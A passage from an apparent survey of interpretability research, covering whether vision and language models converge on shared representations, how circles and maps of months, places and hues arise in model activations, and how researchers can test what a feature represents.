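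They first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all pairs of inputs, and found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter exactly how similar a model makes an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but a trend is weaker evidence if researchers chose the measure after seeing that another one barely showed it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the same complaint, stating that the link between performance and similarity is limited to neighbor overlap.

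### Correcting for the size of the models

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to the world. Wide layers have so many dimensions that patterns in unrelated activations line up by chance. Deep models also give researchers more pairs of layers to choose from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, and the best of 1,600 will tend to score higher than the best of 144 even if the models have nothing in common.

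To estimate the effect of chance, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and again took the best pair of layers. If s is the real score and τ is a score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. With τ = 0.3, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.29.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. (A small but steady rise can produce a correlation as high as 0.86.) For neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about which items are neighbors, but not about how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on local neighborhoods and not on a global structure.

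*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The researchers tested a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they joined all the items into one network with the shortest total length of links, then counted the links that two models shared. After the same correction, more capable models still shared more links, but the trend flattened as the researchers required the linked items to be at similar distances too.

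That measure is largely local. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbor. They also found that the correction may subtract too much from some models' scores, because the best score for shuffled captions can come from different layers than the best real score. For Meta's first Llama models, the correction changed the trend between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth, the corrected trend stayed positive. Global structure may therefore be converging, though the evidence for local agreement is stronger.

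### A larger collection of images

In a collection of 1,024 images, a vision model and a language model can agree because there are few close matches. If only two of the images show cars, both models will place those two near each other. In a larger collection, the vision model's closest match for a car might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

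Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by keeping the original 1,024 items as queries and adding many more possible neighbors. The table gives the overlap between a vision model and a language model:

| Items to choose from | Nearest neighbor only | Ten nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections, so collection size alone doesn't eliminate agreement. Vision models also kept their agreement with language models when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories, such as which pictures show cars.

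Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer together in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues accept that the larger collection is a finer test, but argue that models with the same representation would pass it. That is a fair test of whether models have the same representation, but it is too strict a test of whether they track the same world. A car's pose and its make are both real properties, yet an accurate pose detector and an accurate make detector would often disagree about which cars are most alike. Low agreement therefore isn't good evidence against the detector reading either.

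Some of the disagreement arises because the captions lack detail. When Koepke and colleagues used longer captions, agreement rose, but it leveled off at 100 to 250 words. Even then, agreement about the full ranking of distances was only 51–58% as high between vision and language models as it was between vision models. They conclude that the two kinds of model organize the same information differently. But another AI model wrote the captions, and even the longest ones may have left out visual details that the vision models use.

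They also checked whether the original trend continued in a set of 55 language models that included recent ones. It didn't continue on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, where a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models worse than guessing the newer models' average did. It partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

### What similarity leaves open

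Two models can agree perfectly on these measures without having the same features. One might have separate neurons for temperature and rainfall, while the other has neurons for their sum and difference. With suitable scaling, the distances between inputs are the same in both models, so they get a perfect score, but only the first has a temperature neuron. Other evidence is needed to show that models share individual neurons. For example, Dravid and colleagues (2023), cited by Huh and colleagues, found that some neurons in different vision models respond to the same patterns.

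Similarity between models also doesn't settle what their activations represent, as Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Two classifiers that mistake cows at night for horses could agree perfectly, and we still wouldn't know whether they represent horses or "horses or cows at night".

An extreme case is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. Swampman's brain would match the person's on every measure of similarity. But if a state's content depends on its history, as in Millikan's theory, Swampman's brain states would at first represent nothing. Landau and Keren favor Nicholas Shea's version of this approach, in which learning from feedback can supply the necessary history. Trained networks have such a history, so their states can represent something, but to find out what two similar states represent,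 researchers have to examine how each model came to have its state and what its later layers do with it.

Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee that people could label the shared feature. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that two models could converge on a distinction that humans have no concept for.

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) make the more modest claim that the vectors models assign to words, images and sounds share a common structure. They take no position on whether that structure is becoming more similar or more accurate. Among the evidence they review is a study in which Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model's image categories to a language model's words without any paired examples. This classified 51.1% of images correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

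Ramidi and Scharp reject the further claim that this structure represents the fundamental level of reality. The word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, its translation has similar neighbors in Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, although there are no dragons. This is a good objection to reading every shared structure as a map of real things. It is less effective against Huh and colleagues, because by "reality" they mean whatever generates the data, and that includes the people who write about dragons and draw them.

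### Agreement from shared equipment

Ramidi and Scharp attribute the common structure to the people who produce the data. Words that occur together tend to refer to things people experience together, and objects that appear together in photographs also tend to be things people experience together. If so, models agree partly because they all learn from the world as humans perceive it.

People with normal color vision agree closely about which lights match because they have the same three types of cone. In the earlier four-band example, the lights (4, 4, 4, 4) and (4, 5, 2, 7) look the same to all of them, and asking more of these people would not reveal the difference. Someone with a fourth type of cone, sensitive only to band 3, could tell the lights apart, because that cone would respond 4 to the first and 2 to the second. The agreement does reflect a fact about the lights, that they produce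 the same three totals, but it is no evidence that the lights are the same.

Models share several kinds of equipment. Ordinary cameras record roughly the wavelengths people can see, and image compression discards details people rarely notice. Bosch and colleagues made a similar point about networks that learn from human photographs and categories.

The color experiment in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* has this problem. Huh and colleagues arranged colors by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and separately by language models' activations for 20 color words. Both layouts roughly matched CIELAB, a standard color space in which equal distances are meant to look like equal differences to people. The match is impressive because pixels and sentences are such different data. But all three layouts depend on human color vision, since camera channels suit human cones, people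 with those cones chose the color words, and CIELAB describes human perception. The objects in the photographs surely affect the result too, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the cones.

Models can also resemble one another because their networks share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models, whose weights were still random, were more similar to one another than trained models were. Some of the similarity between models therefore requires no learning about the world, and training may even reduce it. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models that read text only from left to right had higher CKA scores with one another than with a model that reads in both directions. Neighbor overlap showed no such division. Because models with different designs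 usually also differ in their training, this comparison can't isolate the effect of design.

### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing a vision model with a language model changes the sensors, data and task all at once, but the data still comes from humans. Agreement between models would be better evidence that they track the same world if it persisted when researchers changed each of these factors separately.

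*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) varied the tasks that models were trained on. The "world" was a map of 5,075 real cities. The models never saw the coordinates, only code names for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross. Models trained on just one of the seven tasks arranged the cities in very different ways. For example, the distance task produced thread-like shapes, and the angle task produced a surface. Models trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in several layers.

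This supports the argument that training on more tasks leaves fewer workable representations. It also shows that sharing a world isn't enough to make models agree, since the single-task models' data came from the same map. But all of the models had the same architecture, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the agreement would remain if their architectures differed.

Park then took a model trained on all seven tasks and added 100 invented cities by training it further on one task at a time. After training on angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after training on distances it could not. If the model used a single map for every task, learning where a city is should have helped with all of them. Either the model doesn't have such a map, or the extra training on distances failed to update it.

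Ramidi and Scharp suggest getting data from simulated worlds in which researchers control the hidden causes, and from comparisons with neural recordings from other species. A simulation could give two models separate samples from the same world while keeping their sensors and tasks the same.

In color science, Lee and colleagues replaced the human cones with three sensors that didn't overlap, kept the same natural scenes, and found that the opponent axes remained. Researchers could run a similar test on networks by recording scenes in many wavelength bands, converting them into images for human-like sensors and for very different ones, and training a separate network on each set. If the networks still agreed, the cause could not be human cones but could be regularities in natural light, which partly explain the opponent axes. Even then, the agreement would not show that each shared feature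 is a detector.

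## Does world-like geometry come from the world or from patterns in text?

Researchers have found maps, timelines and circles in the activations of language models trained only on text. These shapes could arise because the models track the world, but patterns in how words occur together can produce the same shapes. Finding a world-like shape therefore doesn't settle what a feature represents.

### Maps, timelines and circles

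Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of places, people, works and news events. They fitted linear probes to predict each item's location or date from the activation at the end of its name. The table gives the R² of these probes on new names, for the largest model:

| Names | Predicted quantity | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
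| Places in the United States | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.885 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better, and smaller models scored lower.

High scores like these don't prove that the model has a map. Suppose the model has one direction for each country and no other information about location. A probe could multiply the activation along each country's direction by that country's latitude, then add up the results. It would predict its country's latitude for every town and score well, but the latitudes would be stored in the probe's weights rather than in the model.

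Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves and tested it by fitting probes without any places from one country, then predicting where those places were. They measured error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For a typical place, this error was 16%, compared with 7% when the probe had been fitted with places from that country. Guessing would give 50%. The probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned something map-like, and they note that a hierarchy of regions could still explain it.

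"Language Models Represent Space and Time" gives better evidence that a model uses information about time. In the smallest Llama-2 model, fixing the output of a single neuron whose activity correlated with release dates changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped similar SAE directions and looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

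A circle is one feature by their definition because it doesn't split into two independent ones. On a circle of radius 1, a point with a horizontal coordinate of 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0. Latitude and longitude, their example of a feature that does split, constrain each other much less.

Engels and colleagues also moved activations along the circles, which affected the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. But a model can have a circle without using it to calculate. Feucht and colleagues found in 2026 that a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition.

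It is also unclear whether positions between two days on the circle represent anything. They might represent the time of day, with Monday evening a little closer to Tuesday than Monday morning is. Engels and colleagues found shifts of this kind. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced them in Llama 3.1, but they were small. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases with no connection to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did.

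Gupta and colleagues then moved a day's activation up to halfway towards the next day's and asked the model when a train would leave. The predicted time changed by at most a little over a minute, whereas an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation moved towards the center of the circle instead of around it, so the gaps between days did not represent uncertainty either.

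So the circle seems to consist of seven separate states in calendar order. This may not be true of hues, which vary continuously. Gupta and colleagues leave hues for future work.

### How word counts can produce a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains the maps, timelines and circles in model representations with a single assumption about text. The assumption is that how often two words occur near each other, adjusted for how common each word is, depends only on the distance in time or space between the things they name. After that adjustment, January and March would occur near each other about as often as June and August.

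Their proofs are about word embeddings, simple models that give each word one fixed vector. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. Training then roughly amounts to choosing vectors whose dot products match

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

This quantity is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they occur together more often. It is close to the pointwise mutual information in Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence.

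Four seasons are enough to show how a circle appears. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbors and 0.2 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, because only the distance between seasons matters. Multiplying a list of four numbers by this matrix usually changes its pattern, but four patterns keep their form and only change in size. The factor by which each one grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue:

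| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

To turn the patterns into coordinates, scale each one to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) gives every season the same coordinate, 0.74, so it doesn't distinguish them. The pair with eigenvalue 0.8 gives these positions:

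- Winter: (0.63, 0)
- Spring: (0, 0.63)
- Summer: (−0.63, 0)
- Autumn: (0, −0.63)

These are evenly spaced points on a circle, in the right order. The two patterns behind them are the cosine and sine of the time of year, sampled once a quarter. Their eigenvalues are equal, so the points lie on a circle rather than an ellipse, and rotating the two axes doesn't change the fit. The counts therefore give no reason to treat a winter–summer axis as more basic than one from late winter to late summer.

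The pattern with eigenvalue 0.2 raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found this shape for the months too and called it "Calendar Pringles". With all four coordinates, the dot products reproduce the original table. For example, the dot product of winter and summer is 0.55 − 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.2.

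The circle depends on similarity falling with distance. Suppose writers mostly contrasted opposite seasons, so that opposites had a similarity of 0.5 and neighbors only 0.2. The eigenvalues, in the same order, would be 1.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1. The main difference would separate winter and summer from spring and autumn, and a plot of the two strongest differences wouldn't show the circle.

Real text about months has the right properties. In 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, the similarity between two months depends mostly on the interval between them and falls off roughly exponentially. The theory then gives a wave that completes n cycles a year an amplitude proportional to

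1/√(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ measures how slowly the similarity falls. The slowest wave is the largest, so the two strongest components form a circle. The months do form one, both in embeddings from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. "May" is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moves onto the circle when the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve, which is also made up of waves. A weighted sum of enough waves comes close to a straight line, which helps explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes work. A probe's squared error should fall in proportion to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of components the probe can use. Halving the squared error would take about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places.

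For maps, Karkada and colleagues built an artificial table for the 48 contiguous US states in which the similarity between two states depended only on the distance between their centers. The table's strongest patterns varied slowly across the country, and similar patterns appeared in the Wikipedia embeddings and in Gemma. Gemma's strongest pattern, however, mainly picked out states whose names have two tokens, such as New York, so geography was not the only thing that organized the states. The researchers discarded that pattern before making the comparison.

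### Erasing the pairs of months

If the circle came directly from how often months occur together, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence that pairs two months. In practice, they edited the table of counts, setting every month–month entry to the level that chance would predict and leaving the rest alone. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their dot products closely matched the values that the researchers had erased. (They left "May" out when they plotted the circle.)

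Even when the table has no information about how often the months occur with each other, two winter months get similar vectors because they occur with the same other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, while "beach" occurs more often with August. In a smaller test, a table with only the months and ten seasonal words was enough to put the months in order, but using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words was not.

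Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, the time of year t. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is largest at zero and falls as t moves away from the word's peak. If the time of year is the only thing that links the words, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on the gap between the two peaks. The assumption behind the circle therefore follows from a shared hidden cause. The circle's eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the erased months account for only 12 × 12 = 144 entries. With a limited number of dimensions, the embeddings capture the broad seasonal pattern and can't reproduce 144 exceptions to it.

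### Two readings of the same result

The result fits the detector reading well. The time of year depends on the earth's position in its orbit, and people write about skiing and beaches at different times of year because the weather changes. The embeddings recovered the order of the months even without the most direct evidence for it, as expected if they track the time of year itself and not just particular pairs of words.

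It also fits the construction reading, because the waves follow from the counts and the way the embeddings compress them. The mathematics would be the same if the text described an imaginary world. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 paper by Louwerse and Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth.

These readings conflict less than they seem to, because text can carry information about the world. A newspaper's weather page is only text, but a reader can learn yesterday's temperature from it. Karkada and colleagues explain how the geometry gets into a model, but finding out what it tracks requires cases in which the text and the world differ.

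The curve formed by the embeddings of historical years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia contains so much text about those years. Time didn't pass at a different rate during the wars, so the positions of the years partly reflect what people write about.

The days of the week form a circle in the model's representations, much as the months do, although the week matches no cycle in the sky or the weather. A circle is therefore not evidence of a physical cycle. It can still accurately represent a real convention, since Thursday does follow Wednesday in the calendar.

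If the text were written only by Australians, "ski" should move towards July and August on the circle of months, but the months should keep their order. "Cold" would then be the wrong label for the January end of an axis, even though "time of year" would still be right for the whole circle.

Large language models may also learn more than they could from counts of how often words appear together. Writers often mention London and New York together, though they are an ocean apart, so an embedding based only on these counts might place them too close together. A large model could correct the error using sentences about flight times or time zones. Comparing the model's distances for such pairs with the true distances would show how far its map depends on simple counts. The close match for months and states leaves that question open.

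### Color in models that read only text

Hue circles also appear in language models. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under plausible assumptions, the cosine similarity of two activations reflects the length of the shortest path between them along such a curve. But that length might match how similar two colors look to people, or only how similarly people use the words for them.

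An early comparison, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), found that the activations for color words in text-only models partly match CIELAB, a perceptual color space. Simple models that learn from word pairs showed some of this match. BERT and other large models matched markedly better, so word-pair counts don't explain all of it.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) are less optimistic in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. They used color descriptions that people wrote in up to ten languages, such as "dark green" and "dull teal", and compared the distances between activations with the distances between the colors in CIELAB. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score for the English descriptions peaked at about 0.2 in the first few layers and fell by about 80% by the last layer.

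Descriptions of the same colors in different languages matched each other much better. Their scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 at the embedding layer, before any processing, and from 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of color language, partly shared across languages, rather than a geometry of color perception.

The contrast is probably real but hard to interpret. Sample size doesn't explain the gap. Small samples can raise this kind of score, and some of the languages had only a few hundred descriptions, but when the researchers cut the English set to 122 descriptions, its match with CIELAB still peaked at only 0.20 to 0.26. Shared vocabulary may explain some of the gap. For example, Portuguese speakers sometimes wrote "navy", and Korean has a word for red borrowed from English.

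The descriptions also have meanings besides color. One English entry is "shark skin", whose activation presumably has as much to do with sharks as with gray. Descriptions that contained a basic color word such as "red" or "green" matched CIELAB three to four times better than the others. In Llama 3.1, their peak score was 0.36, compared with 0.09 for the others. The low overall score therefore partly reflects the other content of the descriptions. A linear probe also classified colors as warm or cool with 96.7% accuracy from layer 6 of Mistral 7B, so information about hue was clearly available there.

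Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, report a clear hue circle in text-only models. It is weak in the earliest layers, clearest in the early-middle ones, and weaker again towards the output. Their methods differ from those of Loyola and colleagues in several ways:

| | Loyola and colleagues | Singh and Chopra |
|---|---|---|
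| Description of the color | Words, such as "dark green" | Codes, such as #9B081A |
| Activation | Average over all tokens | Last token only |
| Standard of comparison | Distances in CIELAB | People's judgments of similarity |
| Result | Weak match, best in the first few layers | Hue circle, best in the early-middle layers |

The choice of token could explain why the two studies found the best match at different depths, but its effect isn't consistent across models. At the start of the network, the activation for the last token of #9B081A contains only the end of the code, and the model needs a few layers to bring in the earlier digits. An average over "dark red", by contrast, includes the vector for "red" from the start. When Loyola and colleagues used only the last token, the best layer in Llama moved from 0 to 3, but in Qwen it stayed at 0, and in three other models the match fell below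 0.08.

The codes may also make a hue circle easier to produce. The code #9B081A, for example, specifies 155 units of red, 8 of green and 26 of blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. Subtracting these values from each other is enough to arrange colors in a circle, as in the earlier example with four bands of light. The models may therefore be converting three numbers into a hue, with little help from what people have written about how colors look. Repeating the experiment with color names instead of codes would help to test this.

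Lightness could account for more of the disagreement. In the simplest version of CIELAB, a dark blue and a pale blue with the same hue and saturation but lightness values of 25 and 85 are 60 units apart. Two opposite hues of equal lightness, each 30 units from gray, are also 60 units apart. A model that encoded only hue would put the two blues in the same place and the opposite hues far apart. It would have a perfect hue circle and still match CIELAB poorly, particularly on a set of colors like Loyola and colleagues', which runs from nearly black to nearly white.

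The two results can both be right, because text-only models can encode hue without encoding all of perceived color, and the way researchers name a color affects how much of its geometry they find. Neither study changed the activations to test whether the models use this geometry.

A perfect match with CIELAB would also not show that a model tracks physical color, because CIELAB describes human perception. Metamers, which look the same but have different spectra, have the same position in CIELAB. A text model that puts red and violet close together matches human vision rather than the order of wavelengths.

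This makes color hard to fit into the usual choice between detectors and constructions. People's visual systems construct the hue circle, but the resulting judgments and word choices are facts that a text model can track. A hue feature might therefore be a fairly good detector of how colors look to people.

### Color in models that also receive images

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so they receive information about light more directly. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. They made images of a single square in each of 100 hues, evenly spaced around the HSV color wheel, a standard arrangement of the colors on a screen. For each hue, they averaged the activations from the part of the model that converts images for the language model, then removed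 what all the hues had in common.

The resulting vectors formed a closed loop, as expected, because the researchers sampled the colors around a closed loop and any system that responds smoothly to small changes in color would preserve it. The uneven spacing is more informative. Greens were crowded together, and Savietto and colleagues describe the loop as bent towards the categories of natural language. The similarity between two hues fell steadily until they were about 90° apart on the wheel, reached a minimum, and then rose again. Cosine similarity is therefore a good guide to the distance between nearby hues but not between distant ones.

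The models do use vectors of this kind. In a related experiment with six colors and 60 photographs, the researchers removed the part of the activation that pointed along one color's vector and added the same amount along another's. This could make Qwen describe a red rose as blue. Across the three models, the answer changed to the new color in 85% to 96% of attempts.

The researchers also trained probes to recognize the six colors, with at least 99.6% accuracy. But using the probes' directions to change the color worked in only 3.7% of attempts in Qwen and Gemma, and 61.1% in InternVL. A direction can therefore identify a color almost perfectly even if the model doesn't use that direction for the color.

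The bent spacing also affects behavior. The researchers showed each model a set of colored squares and asked which was most like a target color. They predicted the model's confidence from how much closer its choice was to the target than the alternatives were, measuring closeness either by similarity between the vectors or by distance around the HSV wheel. Vector similarity correlated with confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for HSV distance. The two measures were about equally good at predicting which square the model would choose.

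It is less clear that color names cause the bending. Equal steps around the HSV wheel don't look equal to people, and a long run of its greens look much alike. A model that perfectly reproduced human perception would crowd the greens together too, even if it had never processed a color word. HSV distance is also a weak baseline in the test of confidence, and CIELAB distance would have been a stronger one. Savietto and colleagues leave open whether the language model's tokens cause the bending.

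Comparing languages that divide colors differently could help answer this question. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboi*), while English uses "blue" for both. Researchers could train two copies of a vision-language model on the same images, one with English captions and the other with Russian. If the gap between dark and light blues were larger in the Russian copy, the color names would probably be the cause. If the spacing were the same in both copies, it would more likely come from the images or from the way screens encode color.

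## How to test a claim about what a feature represents

Vision scientists have no instrument that measures hue in the outside world, so they test claims about color by predicting how people will respond to particular lights. Interpretability researchers can similarly test claims about features by predicting what a model will do. The prediction they should test depends on what they claim about the feature.

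### How color scientists test dimensions with no physical counterpart

In a color-matching experiment, a person typically looks at two half circles of light, one containing a test light and the other a mixture of three primary lights, such as red, green and blue. The person adjusts the primaries until the two halves look the same. If no mixture is vivid enough, they can add a primary to the test light, which counts as a negative amount of that primary. *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities* (Stockman and Rider, 2023) explains that researchers can predict these matches from the sensitivities of the three cone types. For example, a yellow light should match a mixture of red and green that produces the same cone signals. The prediction fails if someone whose cones have those sensitivities can tell the two apart.

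In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (2025), Fong, Doyle and colleagues used color matching to test a more surprising prediction. Every natural light that excites M cones also excites L or S cones. If color depends on the cone signals, exciting M cones alone should produce a color that no natural light can produce. The researchers mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small patch of each person's retina, tracked the eye's movements, and aimed tiny laser pulses at the M cones. People described the color as an extremely vivid blue-green and had to dilute it with white light before it matched even a single-wavelength teal, the most vivid natural color of that hue.

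As a control, Fong and colleagues sometimes aimed the same pulses two cones away from their targets. People then saw the laser's ordinary color instead of the new one, so the effect depended on which cones received the light. The test was only partial, because the researchers estimate that neighboring cones captured about two-thirds of the light.

Hue cancellation tests Hering's opponent axes. A person looks at a reddish light and adds green until the mixture looks neither reddish nor greenish, and the amount of green measures how red the light was. Suppose the red–green axis is a weighted sum of cone signals. A yellow and a blue that both look neither reddish nor greenish then have a value of zero on that axis, and so should any mixture of the two. Making either light brighter should keep the value at zero, since any multiple of zero is zero.

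Cicerone, Krantz and Larimer (1975), in *Opponent-process additivity—III*, tested these predictions on four observers whose eyes had adapted to colored lights. Adaptation changed which lights looked neither reddish nor greenish, but the predictions about mixtures and brightness mostly held. They failed slightly after observers adapted to red light and more clearly after they adapted to bright yellow light. The predictions were less accurate for the yellow–blue axis. When observers mixed red and blue to get a red that was neither yellowish nor bluish, they tended to need proportionally less blue as the lights got brighter. A weighted sum is therefore a reasonable approximation for red–green but not for yellow–blue. The researchers could discover this without finding anything in the light that corresponds to either axis.

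Correctly predicting people's responses may reveal little about the mechanism behind them. *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* ran the classic experiment on a network whose output was identical to its input. The network produced cancellation curves much like people's, whether its input was cone signals, the red, green and blue values of a digital image, or opponent signals. The curves became less like people's when the researchers changed the wavelengths of the canceling lights, so their shape depends largely on which lights the experimenter chose. Evidence that the brain subtracts cone signals has to come from other sources, such as recordings from neurons.

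### Four claims about a feature

Researchers can make at least four claims about a model feature, each of which needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Control | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tracks a quantity | Vary the quantity separately from likely proxies | New inputs in which the quantity and the proxy still agree | The feature follows the proxy |
| The model uses it | Change the feature and check for a predicted effect | Edits that change nothing, and random edits of the same size | No specific effect, even with backup routes blocked |
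| It is the model's own unit | Compare it with rival units that make different predictions | New SAE settings, and a network with random weights | A rival predicts the model's behavior better |
| It reveals something new about the world | Test a prediction outside the model | Similar cases in which the feature is inactive | The prediction is no more accurate than for the similar cases |

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so Lamsiyah and colleagues judge evidence against the specific claim. For example, a label has weak support if it rests only on a few selected examples, and moderate support if it predicts the feature's activity on new positive and negative examples. Its support is stronger if it also holds up on near misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

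### Does the feature track the quantity?

Suppose a feature seems to track whether a letter is a complaint, but it actually responds only to the word "unfortunately". If 95% of natural letters are either complaints that contain the word or other letters that don't, the feature will be 95% accurate as a detector of complaints.

Now suppose the researchers write 1,000 new letters in which the word and the complaint are independent:

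- 250 complaints with "unfortunately"
- 250 complaints without it
- 250 thank-you letters with "unfortunately"
- 250 thank-you letters without it

The feature is right about the first and last groups and wrong about the other two, so it scores 50%, which is no better than guessing. A feature that really tracked complaints but made random errors 5% of the time would look identical to it on the natural letters:

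| | Natural letters | Natural letters where word and complaint disagree | New letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to the word | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| Tracks complaints, with 5% random errors | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Collecting more natural letters helps separate the two features only if the researchers look specifically at letters that contain the word or the complaint but not both. If the two always occur together in natural letters, the researchers have to write letters that contain only one.

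The new letters might also be strange in ways unrelated to "unfortunately". The groups in which the word and the complaint agree are a control for this. If the feature does badly on them too, the new writing is probably the problem.

Researchers should choose what to hold constant based on the claim. A feature for the past tense should still activate when the verb changes, as Lamsiyah and colleagues' advice on grammatical features implies, but a feature for one particular word need not activate once that word is removed. To test a feature labeled "reasoning", researchers can insert typical reasoning phrases into unrelated text and rewrite real reasoning without those phrases. The label is wrong if the feature activates on the inserted phrases but not on the rewritten reasoning.

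A feature can track something and still make isolated mistakes, as the horse neuron does when it responds to cows at night. But the complaint label fails because the errors follow a pattern that another label predicts. Researchers can only run this test on proxies they have thought of, so a feature that passes might still be tracking one they missed.

### Does the model use the feature?

Researchers often test whether a model uses a feature by *patching* it, which means copying part of the activation from one input into the model's run on another. If the output changes as expected, they may conclude that the model normally relies on the part they copied. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this conclusion can be wrong.

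Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an activation that has three entries, in a model whose output is the sum of the second and third:

| Input | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The first entry differs between the inputs, but the model ignores it. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant (zero for both inputs). Only the third entry causes the difference in output.

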